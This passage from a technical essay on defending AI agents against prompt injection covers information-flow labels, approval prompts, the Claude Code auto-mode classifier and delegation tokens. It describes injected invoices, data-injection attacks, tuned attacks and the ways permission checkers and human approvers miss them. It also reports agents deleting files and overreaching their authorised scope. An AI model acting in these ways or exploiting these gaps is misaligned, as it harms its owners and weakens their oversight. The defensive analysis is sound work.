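So one untrusted input is enough to make a result untrusted. The payment rule now allows `pay` only if `label(amount) ⊔ label(to_account) = T`. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the same rule as an example, requiring at every point in a run that neither the recipient nor the amount of a transfer derives from an untrusted source.

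In conventional software, the code determines which inputs can affect which outputs, but any word in a language model's context may affect any word of its output. The software enforcing the rule therefore has to assume that everything the model has read affected everything it writes afterwards. Once an ordinary agent opens the invoice, all its later output is untrusted, and the rule blocks even a payment to an account number that the owner typed in.

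Costa and colleagues measured how much this assumption reduces task completion. When they added label checks to an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, the share of banking tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

The solution is to keep the invoice away from the model that decides what to do. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed using two models. A privileged model chooses the tool calls but never reads outside content, while a quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into named variables, which the privileged model can pass on without seeing their contents.

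In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a gap in this arrangement: it protects the choice of steps but not the data that pass through them. An injected line can still get the quarantined model to return the wrong address or account number. Their system, CaMeL, closes the gap with labels. Adapted from an example that Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives for an email reminder, a plan for the invoice might look like this:

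```
mail    = search_mail("plumber invoice")
invoice = read_attachment(mail)
account = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account number in [invoice]",
                                output = AccountNumber)
pay(amount=180, currency="EUR", to_account=account)
```

The privileged model writes this whole program in a restricted form of Python, using only the owner's request. A custom interpreter then runs it line by line and tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they do not grant a right by themselves.

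When the interpreter reaches the third line, the quarantined model reads the invoice and must answer in the form of an account number. The variable `account` inherits the invoice's tag, which marks it as outside content. At the last line, the interpreter runs the policy for `pay`. This policy is a short Python function that receives the arguments and their tags and allows or refuses the call. The amount came from the owner, but the account number came from the invoice, so the policy refuses the payment or refers it to the owner.

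The injected line can change only the value of `account`. It cannot add a step, such as making a second payment or sending the mailbox to a stranger, because the plan was complete before any model read the invoice.

But the same rule also blocks payment of a genuine invoice, because the plumber's real account number comes from the same document as the thief's and has the same label. According to Willison, CaMeL can proceed without asking when the user's policies already list the recipient as trusted, and can otherwise ask for approval. For a new plumber, then, CaMeL would ask the owner before paying, and the money is safe only if the owner checks the account number before approving.

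### Errors in the tracking

Labels also depend on the program that computes them. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found several errors in CaMeL's interpreter. For instance, inserting an untrusted value into a longer text made the result trusted. CaMeL also marks a variable as secret only when an instruction changes it. If the program skips that instruction only when a secret bank balance is high, the unchanged variable reveals that the balance is high but has no secret tag. CaMeL also retries failed plans in a loop outside the interpreter. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest.

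Garby and colleagues wrote an alternative interpreter with machine-checked proofs that its labels cover all such flows except what an observer can infer from whether a run finishes. CaMeL has no comparable proof. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that a program's running time can leak information even when the labels are correct.

Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL by checking the plan before any of it runs. Their software, CaMeLoT, converts the plan into a finite model of its possible paths and checks every path against the rules. In one example, a rule requires an incident team's approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long analysis. CaMeLoT rejects the plan at the start and returns the path that breaks the rule, so that the language model can repair the plan.

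This check covers every path of the plan, so it can also verify some of the liveness properties that a monitor watching a single run cannot enforce, such as a requirement that the agent eventually close every ticket it opens. However, the result applies only to the model of the plan, and a tool can still fail when the plan runs.

### FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity

Planning without seeing any results is awkward when the next step depends on what a message contains. FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary loop in which a model chooses one tool call at a time. The model sees each tool's result unless that would make its context less trusted, in which case FIDES replaces the result with a variable name.

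If the planning model needs information about a hidden text, it can have a quarantined model answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no to whether an email requests a meeting. That answer carries only one bit, too little to hold an instruction, so a policy may let the planning model read it and act on it. The details of the meeting stay in a variable. FIDES can also set different requirements for different parts of a call. For instance, it can require that the choice to send a message and its recipient be trusted, while allowing the text to come from a web page.

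*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) splits the agent into two with different access rights. The trusted agent can use all of the user's tools but sees untrusted data only as identifiers such as `#DATA0`. The untrusted agent reads the actual data and has few or no access rights. If the trusted agent tries to use untrusted data in a privileged call or follow it as instructions, the system shows the user the data and its source and asks whether to proceed.

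The owner would therefore get a question about the plumber's account number. The owner can also choose to always trust data from that source. If the source is the whole mailbox, the system would then trust data from the thief's next invoice too.

### Results on AgentDojo

Progent, FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity were all tested on AgentDojo. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes a suite of 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases in four simulated settings: a bank, a travel-booking service, Slack, and an office workspace with mail, calendar and files. Each security case combines a user's task with an attacker's goal, and the suite plants text promoting that goal in data the agent will read. According to *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), the tool calls and the resulting state of the simulated world determine success, so an agent's own report does not count.

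The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Task completion is the share of user tasks that the agent completes. The table's figures for CaMeL come from Garby and colleagues' reruns of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. The other figures come from each system's designers, who used GPT-4o.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | 39.9% of cases without it, 1.0% with it | About the same with and without it |
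| FIDES | 152 without it, none with it | 70% to 99% without it, 41% to 59% with it, depending on the setting |
| Prompt Flow Integrity | 81.4% of user tasks affected without it, none with it | 81.4% without it, 61.9% with it |
| CaMeL, banking only | 1 of 240 runs with policies off, none of 231 with them on | 66.7% with policies off, 37.5% with them on |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the tests differed in attacks, models and scoring. Each test also relied on an assumption that matters for real use. Progent's 1.0% rate comes from approving every expansion automatically. The rate was 2.5% when the first draft was frozen for the whole task, and zero when a human reviewed every expansion. Shi and colleagues assumed that this reviewer would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients, but many users are less careful.

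For FIDES, Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but a company that installs such a system won't know in advance which fields attacks will use. It will either leave some of those fields out of its untrusted labels or label more data as untrusted, in which case the agent will complete fewer tasks.

Kim and colleagues counted an attack as defeated whenever their system warned the user, since the user might refuse. Their finding of zero successful attacks therefore doesn't account for users who proceed despite the warning. The system prompted the user 1.49 times per task, compared with 4.11 for an agent that prompts before every tool call. It took 63% longer than an unprotected agent and cost 88% more to run.

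CaMeL's architecture stops many attacks before any policy applies. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 banking cases, the attack needed a tool call that would not normally appear in a plan for the user's task. Policies matter mainly in the other 47. Turning the policies on blocked every attack but nearly halved task completion. Task completion fell by a similar amount with a second model, MiMo-v2.5.

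### Newer models and newer attacks

These results need updating because recent models, like those that Lia and Dipta tested, resist AgentDojo's original attacks fairly well without a defence. Even in Shi and colleagues' tests, attacks on an undefended agent using Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in only 6.8% of cases, and Progent reduced this to 0.5%. *The Devil is in the Context* (November 2026) reran selected original cases with a recent model, and no attack succeeded even without a defence, so those cases can no longer show whether a defence helps.

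*The Devil is in the Context* therefore includes newly generated cases. Attacks succeeded in 17.5% of them without a defence and in 2.5% with CaMeL, which completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected text, let 7.5% of attacks through but kept task completion at 90%. An owner with little to lose might reasonably prefer PromptArmor, but its 7.5% figure is for attacks that nobody had tuned against it. *AutoDojo* shows that tuned attacks can succeed more often even against a filter. Standard attacks on the recent model DeepSeek-v4-Pro succeeded less than 10% of the time with no defence, while adaptive ones reached 13.2% on banking tasks despite a filter.

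False data are harder to stop than false instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 49.1% without a defence, 23.1% with CaMeL's normal policies, and 0% in a strict mode that also tracks indirect influence. The paper cautions that complete policies are much harder to define in real settings.

Garby and colleagues tried to recover the lost task completion with a construct called endorsement. Before their agent reads any outside data, its planning model can declare a specific untrusted value as trusted. This declaration is explicit in the program, so an auditor can find it. On GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice the share CaMeL completed with policies on.

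Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. Both successes were on the same task, in which the user asks the agent to make the payment described in a text file and the attacker replaces the file's contents. This is essentially the same case as the plumber's invoice. When endorsement was unavailable, the labels blocked the attack, but they also made the task impossible when nobody had tampered with the file.

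### Does least privilege make an agent safe?

An agent confined to the rights its task needs can do no harm if three premises are true. The task must determine which rights the agent needs, somebody must be able to write those rights down before the agent starts, and harm must require rights beyond them.

Open-ended tasks challenge the claim that the task determines the rights. If a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's email asks, nobody can know which rights the agent needs until it has read the email. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final answer would solve it whatever the data is. By their count, about 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks are not data-independent, compared with 5% of its office tasks.

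Such requests are also the easiest to exploit. *AutoDojo*'s attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash agent succeeded in 13.9% of banking cases where the user had specified the task fully, and in 66.7% where the user had left most of it to the agent.

The designers answer this objection differently. Progent adds rights during the task, subject to approval. FIDES lets the planning model learn a few bits at a time, and Prompt Flow Integrity asks the user before the agent follows outside instructions. Eleven researchers from IBM, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere accept the objection. Their patterns deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks", according to their summary, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. This restriction makes the premise true, but the agents can no longer do some of what people want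 them for. It seems a sound choice for a payment agent, but not for a general assistant.

Specifying rights in advance is difficult even for a fixed task, because requests are ambiguous. "Pay the plumber" doesn't specify whether a late fee is acceptable or which account to use. Shi and colleagues concede that an ambiguous request can lead to a policy that grants more rights than necessary. On a second test suite, ASB, most of the attacks that got past Progent used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. They doubt that a person could have distinguished these tools from the legitimate ones without being told which to trust.

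The CaMeL paper lists writing and maintaining policies among the system's limitations. Willison, after two decades in application security, still finds such policies hard to think through and is nervous about asking ordinary users to reason about them.

To save the owner work, a model can draft the policy, as in Progent, or tool developers can label their own tools. Kim and colleagues compare this labeling with Google's programming interfaces, where Google classifies access to all of a user's files as more sensitive than access to files the user has picked. The owner then depends on the model or the tool developers to get the policy or labels right.

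All these designs also trust the owner's request, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* identifies as a gap. If an owner pastes a stranger's message into the request, the designs treat the message as part of the owner's instructions and don't label it as untrusted.

The claim that harm requires excess rights is the least plausible of the three. The agent that deleted William Baude's lecture notes had a task that involved changing files. A policy that allowed edits but forbade deletion would still have let it replace a file's contents with an empty page. In a milder example from Costa and colleagues, an instruction in an email makes the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person without exceeding its permissions.

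Here the designers mostly limit their claims. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that change only what the agent tells the user, and attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as text that steers an agent towards the attacker's product when several products would do. CaMeL's designers exclude payments directed by a document. Garby and colleagues regard that case as a limit of information-flow control in general, because blocking the false document while accepting the honest one requires judging what the text means.

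The argument does support a weaker conclusion, that an agent's rights limit the damage it can do. With the policy above and a count of payments, an owner can lose at most 200 euros to the thief, rather than everything in the account. Preventing that loss too requires finding out whose account number is on the invoice. The agent's permissions and labels do not contain this information, but the owner could get it by phoning the plumber.

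## Approval by the user or by a second model

When a policy cannot distinguish the plumber's account number from the thief's, the harness can hold the payment and ask the user or a second model to approve it. Approval here means a decision on one proposed action before it runs. A standing permission covers a whole class of actions in advance, while a review afterwards may lead to a repair but cannot prevent the action. A user asked to approve one command can grant a standing permission with one click, because "don't ask again" also covers similar commands in the future.

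The approver may be the owner, whom Claude Code originally asked, or a second language model, as in Claude Code's auto mode.

### Prompts that hide the effect

An approval protects the owner only if the approver sees what the action will really do, understands it, has time to consider it and sometimes refuses. The harness must also run exactly the action that the approver saw, and request approval again if an argument changes.

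Many approval prompts do not show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 31 of them the prompt displayed a command without its consequences. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run `python3 setup.py` lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, since approving each action individually can mean hundreds of prompts in a session.

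An action can also look harmless because the problem is in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Injected text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name in that request are all unremarkable.

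Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each on requests like this, half of them malicious. Participants who saw only a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw the exact arguments approved 43.3%, and those who also saw the user's original restriction and a log of every step approved 32.5%. A fourth group, which had the same facts as the log but with a sentence explaining how the earlier steps related to the pending one, approved 24.2%. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance.

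The better prompts took longer to answer. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 seconds with the explanatory sentence, so an owner who got a hundred of the longer prompts a day would spend nearly an hour on them. These times come from attentive volunteers in a test where half the requests were malicious.

### Approval fatigue

People who face many prompts tend to stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical safeguards, one that asks the user five times and one that asks 300 times. After hundreds of harmless requests, the user is likely to click through a malicious one, so the safeguard that asks more often can protect less. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or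 show them harmless-looking summaries.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of careless approval, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to take part in what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did not run the dangerous command.

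The testers blocked the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier, the model that reviews actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers blocked about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

### What the study can show

The testers and the classifier judged the same commands, and the gap between them is far too large to be chance. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number of blocked commands only from the classifier's 937 to 943.

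It is less clear how far the 13.6% carries over to real work. The testers worked in a test environment, where a destructive command would not have harmed them, and they knew that someone was evaluating them. An owner whose own lecture notes are at risk might read more carefully. The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose the position of the planted prompt. If the position was not random, differences between testers with short and long sessions could explain some of the decline.

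Anthropic also designed the study and sells the product that scored higher. Anthropic's account gives no false-alarm rate for either side, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic supports the experiment with data from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. However, users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may prefer to approve actions themselves.

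An independent experiment found people much more willing to refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. However, they had few prompts to answer, all in plain language, and should have refused more than a third of them. The overreach was mild, so allowing about 40% of it matters less than approving dangerous commands would.

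In a second group in Yan's study, a model screened the actions first. It referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Referring an action to a person is much weaker than blocking it. Each participant in a third group wrote four rules in advance, for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved two thirds of the overreach.

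### How auto mode's classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the version released in March 2026. Actions that only read or search and edits to files inside the project folder ran without review. The user can inspect and undo those edits through version control. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services went to the classifier.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, because they can contain injected instructions. A separate detector scans those results and adds a warning to the agent's context if they appear to contain an attack.

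The classifier first uses this input to give a yes or no answer, leaning towards blocking. It evaluates the action again, reasoning step by step, only if the first answer is to block. It must assess what a command would do rather than how it looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier assesses the script's contents, so it may catch the home-made payment tool that a rule based on tool names would miss.

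When the classifier blocks an action, the harness returns the reason to the agent with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it stops.

Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. It has also added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve in auto mode, including sending secrets to outsiders.

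In the plumber's case, a classifier of the March design would receive the owner's request to pay the invoice and a tool call with an amount and an account number, but not the invoice itself. The injected line could not mislead the classifier directly, but the classifier also could not detect that the invoice contains two account numbers. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation with a similar example, in which the user never named a particular job and the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Since the classifier treats whatever the agent chose by itself as unauthorised, it might well hold the payment, but it would have the same reason to hold a legitimate payment.

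Downloaded code poses a related problem. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some files with a second package before running the tests. The second package steals data, but the command to download it looks ordinary and its code never appears in the transcript.

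Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts, but wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission check. The tests are good evidence that those models resist these particular attacks, but since so few attacks succeeded without the classifier, they are very weak evidence that it helps.

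### Error rates and base rates

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents. It missed 17% of "overeager" actions, those that went beyond what the user had authorised. The 17% figure is based on only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%.

What these rates mean for an owner depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions that reach the classifier, of which 10 are dangerous:

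false alarms = 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40

misses = 10 × 0.17 = 1.7

The classifier would block about 48 actions, and only 8 of those blocks would be justified. If a person had to decide on every block, five out of six prompts would be false alarms, which would likely teach them to approve without checking. They would still see only 48 prompts instead of 10,000. Auto mode mostly avoids these prompts by sending the block back to the agent, so a false alarm usually leads to just one more attempt.

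The classifier's second stage reduces false alarms but lets through more dangerous actions. The quick first stage alone missed only 6.6% of overeager actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. In the same example, it would miss 0.7 dangerous actions and raise about 850 false alarms. By adding the second stage, Anthropic accepted one more miss to avoid some 800 interruptions. That is reasonable for ordinary coding, but a poor choice for an agent that can empty a bank account.

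In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated the request as permission to overwrite the project's history.

### Why another test found an 81% miss rate

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, or delete old files and code branches. They worded many requests vaguely and placed permitted targets next to forbidden ones with similar names. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, 142 of which involved at least one forbidden target. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81.0%) and blocked 19.8% of the permitted actions. The agent completed 32.8% of tasks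 safely with auto mode on and 29.7% with no permission check.

Part of the gap between 17% and 81% comes from what each test counts. Ji and colleagues included edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. When the expected command was missing, the agent often edited the file that listed the stored objects or running jobs. These edits accounted for 51 of the 115 misses. Among the actions the classifier did review, the miss rate was still 70.3%.

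The cases also differed. Anthropic's 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so at least one person had objected to each. Ji and colleagues wrote theirs to fall on the boundary of what the user had authorised, and they caution that the two rates are not directly comparable.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same 128 tasks, found a more basic reason for much of the high miss rate: the checkers never saw the relevant rules. It tested newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, an agent from Alibaba, whose checkers missed 54%, 93% and 80% of forbidden actions, respectively. But 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool's output. For example, a user might ask the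 agent to delete old files for certain tickets, while the benchmark's answer key permitted deleting only that user's own files.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating whose objects the agent could change and where. On the same recorded actions, the three checkers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and they also blocked fewer permitted actions. Some of the remaining errors arose because Codex weighs permission against risk. It sometimes approved an action it had rated as poorly authorised, because the damage would be limited.

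A stronger model did not have the same effect. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's checking task to Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24 because the model refused to answer the second-stage question, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

### The case for a human approver

Unlike a classifier, an owner who approves a payment can explain the decision and bear the loss. The owner also knows things that no transcript contains. Whoever asked for the old files to be deleted presumably knew that a colleague's files were off limits, which was the information the checkers lacked. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

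The argument from accountability is weaker when owners approve by reflex. An owner who has clicked through fifty prompts and approves the next one out of habit is formally responsible for that action without having controlled it, and the operator can use the record of approval to shift the blame. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to get their own work done while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe.

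Experienced users more often let an agent run without approving each action. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them, and argues that laws should not require a person to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily adding safety.

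The evidence for monitoring is mixed. Anthropic reports that people mostly interrupted to supply missing context or corrections, or because the agent was slow or doing too much. Preventing harm is not among the common reasons it lists. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Users also have to interrupt in time, which may be impossible with a bank transfer. The recommendation against mandatory approval seems right for routine coding commands, but the data behind it come largely from software work and do not justify dropping approval for payments.

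### Approving plans

Alternatively, users can approve a plan before the agent starts. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't show that they catch more dangers, since they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, similarly proposes that agents confirm the goal and scope before they begin.

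Yang and colleagues' results support settling the scope early. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the extra sentence in the request, none of them proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. In the original runs, 91 tasks had ended with forbidden changes. However, the sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, and real users would leave things out.

A plan also can't include details the agent hasn't discovered yet, such as the thief's account number in the invoice. Approving a plan restricts the agent only if software checks later actions against it, as CaMeL's interpreter does.

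### Holding irreversible actions, or making them reversible

An agent can also ask for approval only before actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls in a sample of nearly a million were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent taking 10,000 actions would ask 80 times. A model made this estimate by judging each call in isolation. Almost half of the calls were for software engineering, so an agent that handles mail and payments would have to ask far more often.

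Approval also depends on someone correctly judging which actions are reversible. Auto mode exempted edits to project files on the assumption that users could undo them. In Ji and colleagues' tests, some of those files represented live jobs and stored data. Restoring an earlier version of such a file does not necessarily restart a job that has stopped.

Designers can also make more actions reversible, so that fewer need approval. The harness can move files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them, or hold outgoing mail for ten minutes. William Baude's lecture notes were recovered from earlier versions in Dropbox, which did not depend on anyone having approved or refused an action. But no rollback can recall a secret that the agent has sent to a stranger, and the owner has to notice the mistake before the recovery period ends. In the developer study, only 20% of participants logged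 or audited their agents' actions.

For the plumber's invoice, the harness could let the agent search, save and read without asking, and hold only the payment for the owner's approval. A useful prompt would show that the account number came from the invoice, that the invoice contains a second account number, and that the owner has never paid this account before. The owner would have only one decision to make and a good reason to phone the plumber. If the bank also delayed first payments to new accounts by a day, the owner could still cancel after approving too quickly.

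## On whose authority the agent acts

Suppose Maria owns the invoice agent and has given it her bank password. After the payment, the bank's log contains the line "user Maria paid 180 euros". The line would be the same if Maria had typed the order herself, approved the agent's request after phoning the plumber, or been asleep when the agent paid the thief. If she disputes the payment, the bank cannot tell these cases apart.

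*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this kind of password sharing as common. NIST warns that sharing passwords this way and running an agent under its user's account on a laptop both undermine non-repudiation, the assurance that whoever took an action cannot plausibly deny it later.

### What a login runs together

Identifying an agent means distinguishing it from other agents and from people, usually by a name or number. Authenticating it means checking evidence, such as a signature, that a request really comes from the agent with that identifier. Authorising it means deciding what it may do. Attributing an action means linking it to a person or company that is accountable for it.

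When a customer logs in with a password, the bank authenticates the account and assumes everything else, including which software sent the request, whether it has authority for the action, and who granted that authority. Yet any of these four things can be established without the others. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that knowing which software sent a request reveals very little about whether to allow it. A service can also confirm that an agent has authority for an action without learning who granted it.

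Attribution is partly a legal matter, and more than one party may be responsible. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee who uses an agent, a manager who reviews its actions and the company that employs them both. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) discusses the doctrine of apparent authority, under which people can be bound by a human agent's actions if an outsider could reasonably believe they had authorised them. How courts will apply this to software is uncertain. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, and lost. Giving an agent its own identifier therefore does not release its owner from responsibility.

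### Delegation tokens

A delegation token is a signed statement that gives an agent limited authority to act for someone. OAuth 2.0, a web standard, already supports something similar. For example, it lets a calendar service read a traveller's bookings from an airline without the traveller's airline password. South and colleagues add two tokens to OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth. The agent-ID token describes the agent. The delegation token contains hashes of the agent-ID token and the user's own ID token, along with the scope of the grant and an expiry time or an address for checking whether the user has revoked it.

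For the invoice, Maria would sign in to her identity provider, the company that vouches for her login, and register the agent there. The agent would have its own key pair. She would then sign a grant, which in simplified form might contain:

```
grant A
  signer    Maria
  holder    invoice agent's public key
  may       read statements, pay
  limit     200 EUR in total
  expires   18:00 today
```

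The agent signs a payment order with its own private key and sends it to the bank along with this grant. The bank checks Maria's signature on the grant and the agent's signature on the order. It then checks that the grant has not expired, that it covers payments, and that 180 euros is within the remaining limit.

The agent's signature on the order matters because many existing tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. If the bank also requires proof that the sender has the private key named in the grant, a thief who copies only the grant cannot use it.

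Revoking a grant is harder because its signature remains valid after Maria changes her mind. The bank must either check each request with the identity provider, which reveals to the provider where the agent is active, or accept a delay before it learns of the revocation. A short expiry limits how long the agent can do damage with a withdrawn grant, even if the bank never checks.

The bank can now log that the invoice agent paid 180 euros under Maria's grant A. This is much better evidence than the original log line, but its value depends on who can use which key. In South and colleagues' design, the owner controls the agent's keys, so Maria could sign an order as the agent and then blame the agent. If the agent can use Maria's key, it can write its own grants. Like the earlier Progent policy, grant A does not restrict the payee, so it would not stop the theft.

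### Passing on part of a grant

Suppose the invoice agent starts a sub-agent to find out whether Maria has already paid this bill. The sub-agent needs to read her bank statements but has no reason to move money, so the invoice agent gives it a narrower grant:

```
grant B
  signer    invoice agent
  parent    hash of grant A
  holder    sub-agent's public key
  may       read statements
  expires   14:15 today
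```

When the sub-agent requests the statements, it sends the bank both grants. The bank confirms that Maria signed A, that the holder named in A signed B, and that the holder named in B signed the request. It also compares the terms. If a parent grant permits the operations S up to a limit L until time t, a child grant with terms S′, L′ and t′ is valid only if

S′ ⊆ S, L′ ≤ L and t′ ≤ t.

This is the same kind of subset test that Progent applies to policy updates. It does not depend on the invoice agent behaving well. If injected text gets the agent to write a grant for 5,000 euros, the bank refuses it because A allows only 200. *PAP* (2026) likewise requires a check of scope and lifetime at every level of the chain. It is one of several early drafts circulating at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body.

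However, comparing each grant with its parent does not prevent several sub-agents from overspending together. The invoice agent could give two of them permission to pay 180 euros each. Both grants would pass the test, but together they would allow 360 euros. Preventing this requires a running total for the whole chain. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes reserving the amount against both the single-payment limit and the overall limit before issuing a single-use credential. The reservation would be a single step that no other request can interrupt.

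Sub-agents may also belong to other organisations, with different names for their data and permissions. South and colleagues describe a project-management agent that asks an accounting agent for figures in plain English. The accounting agent replies with its exact interpretation of the request, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and the user or the first agent approves it. This leaves a readable record of the agreement. But if only the accounting agent's side enforces the restriction, the user has to trust that side.

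### Payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed grants, called mandates, for shopping. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines a checkout mandate, which shows the merchant that the agent may make a purchase, and a payment mandate, which shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for it.

Either mandate can be open or closed. A closed mandate covers one exact purchase, identified by the hash of a checkout document signed by the merchant. If Maria is present, she looks at the final purchase and approves the closed mandates. Otherwise, she approves open mandates in advance. These set constraints and contain the agent's public key. The agent later signs the closed mandates, and the merchant and payment companies check them against her constraints. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish.

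The specification treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. Maria therefore consents on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs ordinary code without a language model, and the checks also run in ordinary code. This makes it harder for an agent to grant itself permissions. But a verifier may accept a signature from an agent provider on its trust list instead of one from Maria, in which case the evidence shows that the provider vouched for her consent.

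To stop an agent from approving several purchases under one open mandate, AP2 forbids it to present the mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. This rule fits poorly with the assumption that the agent may be hostile, because a compromised agent could ignore it. *Provable Authority* cites work by Lan and colleagues that adds single-use enforcement to AP2, so that the limit does not depend on the agent's cooperation.

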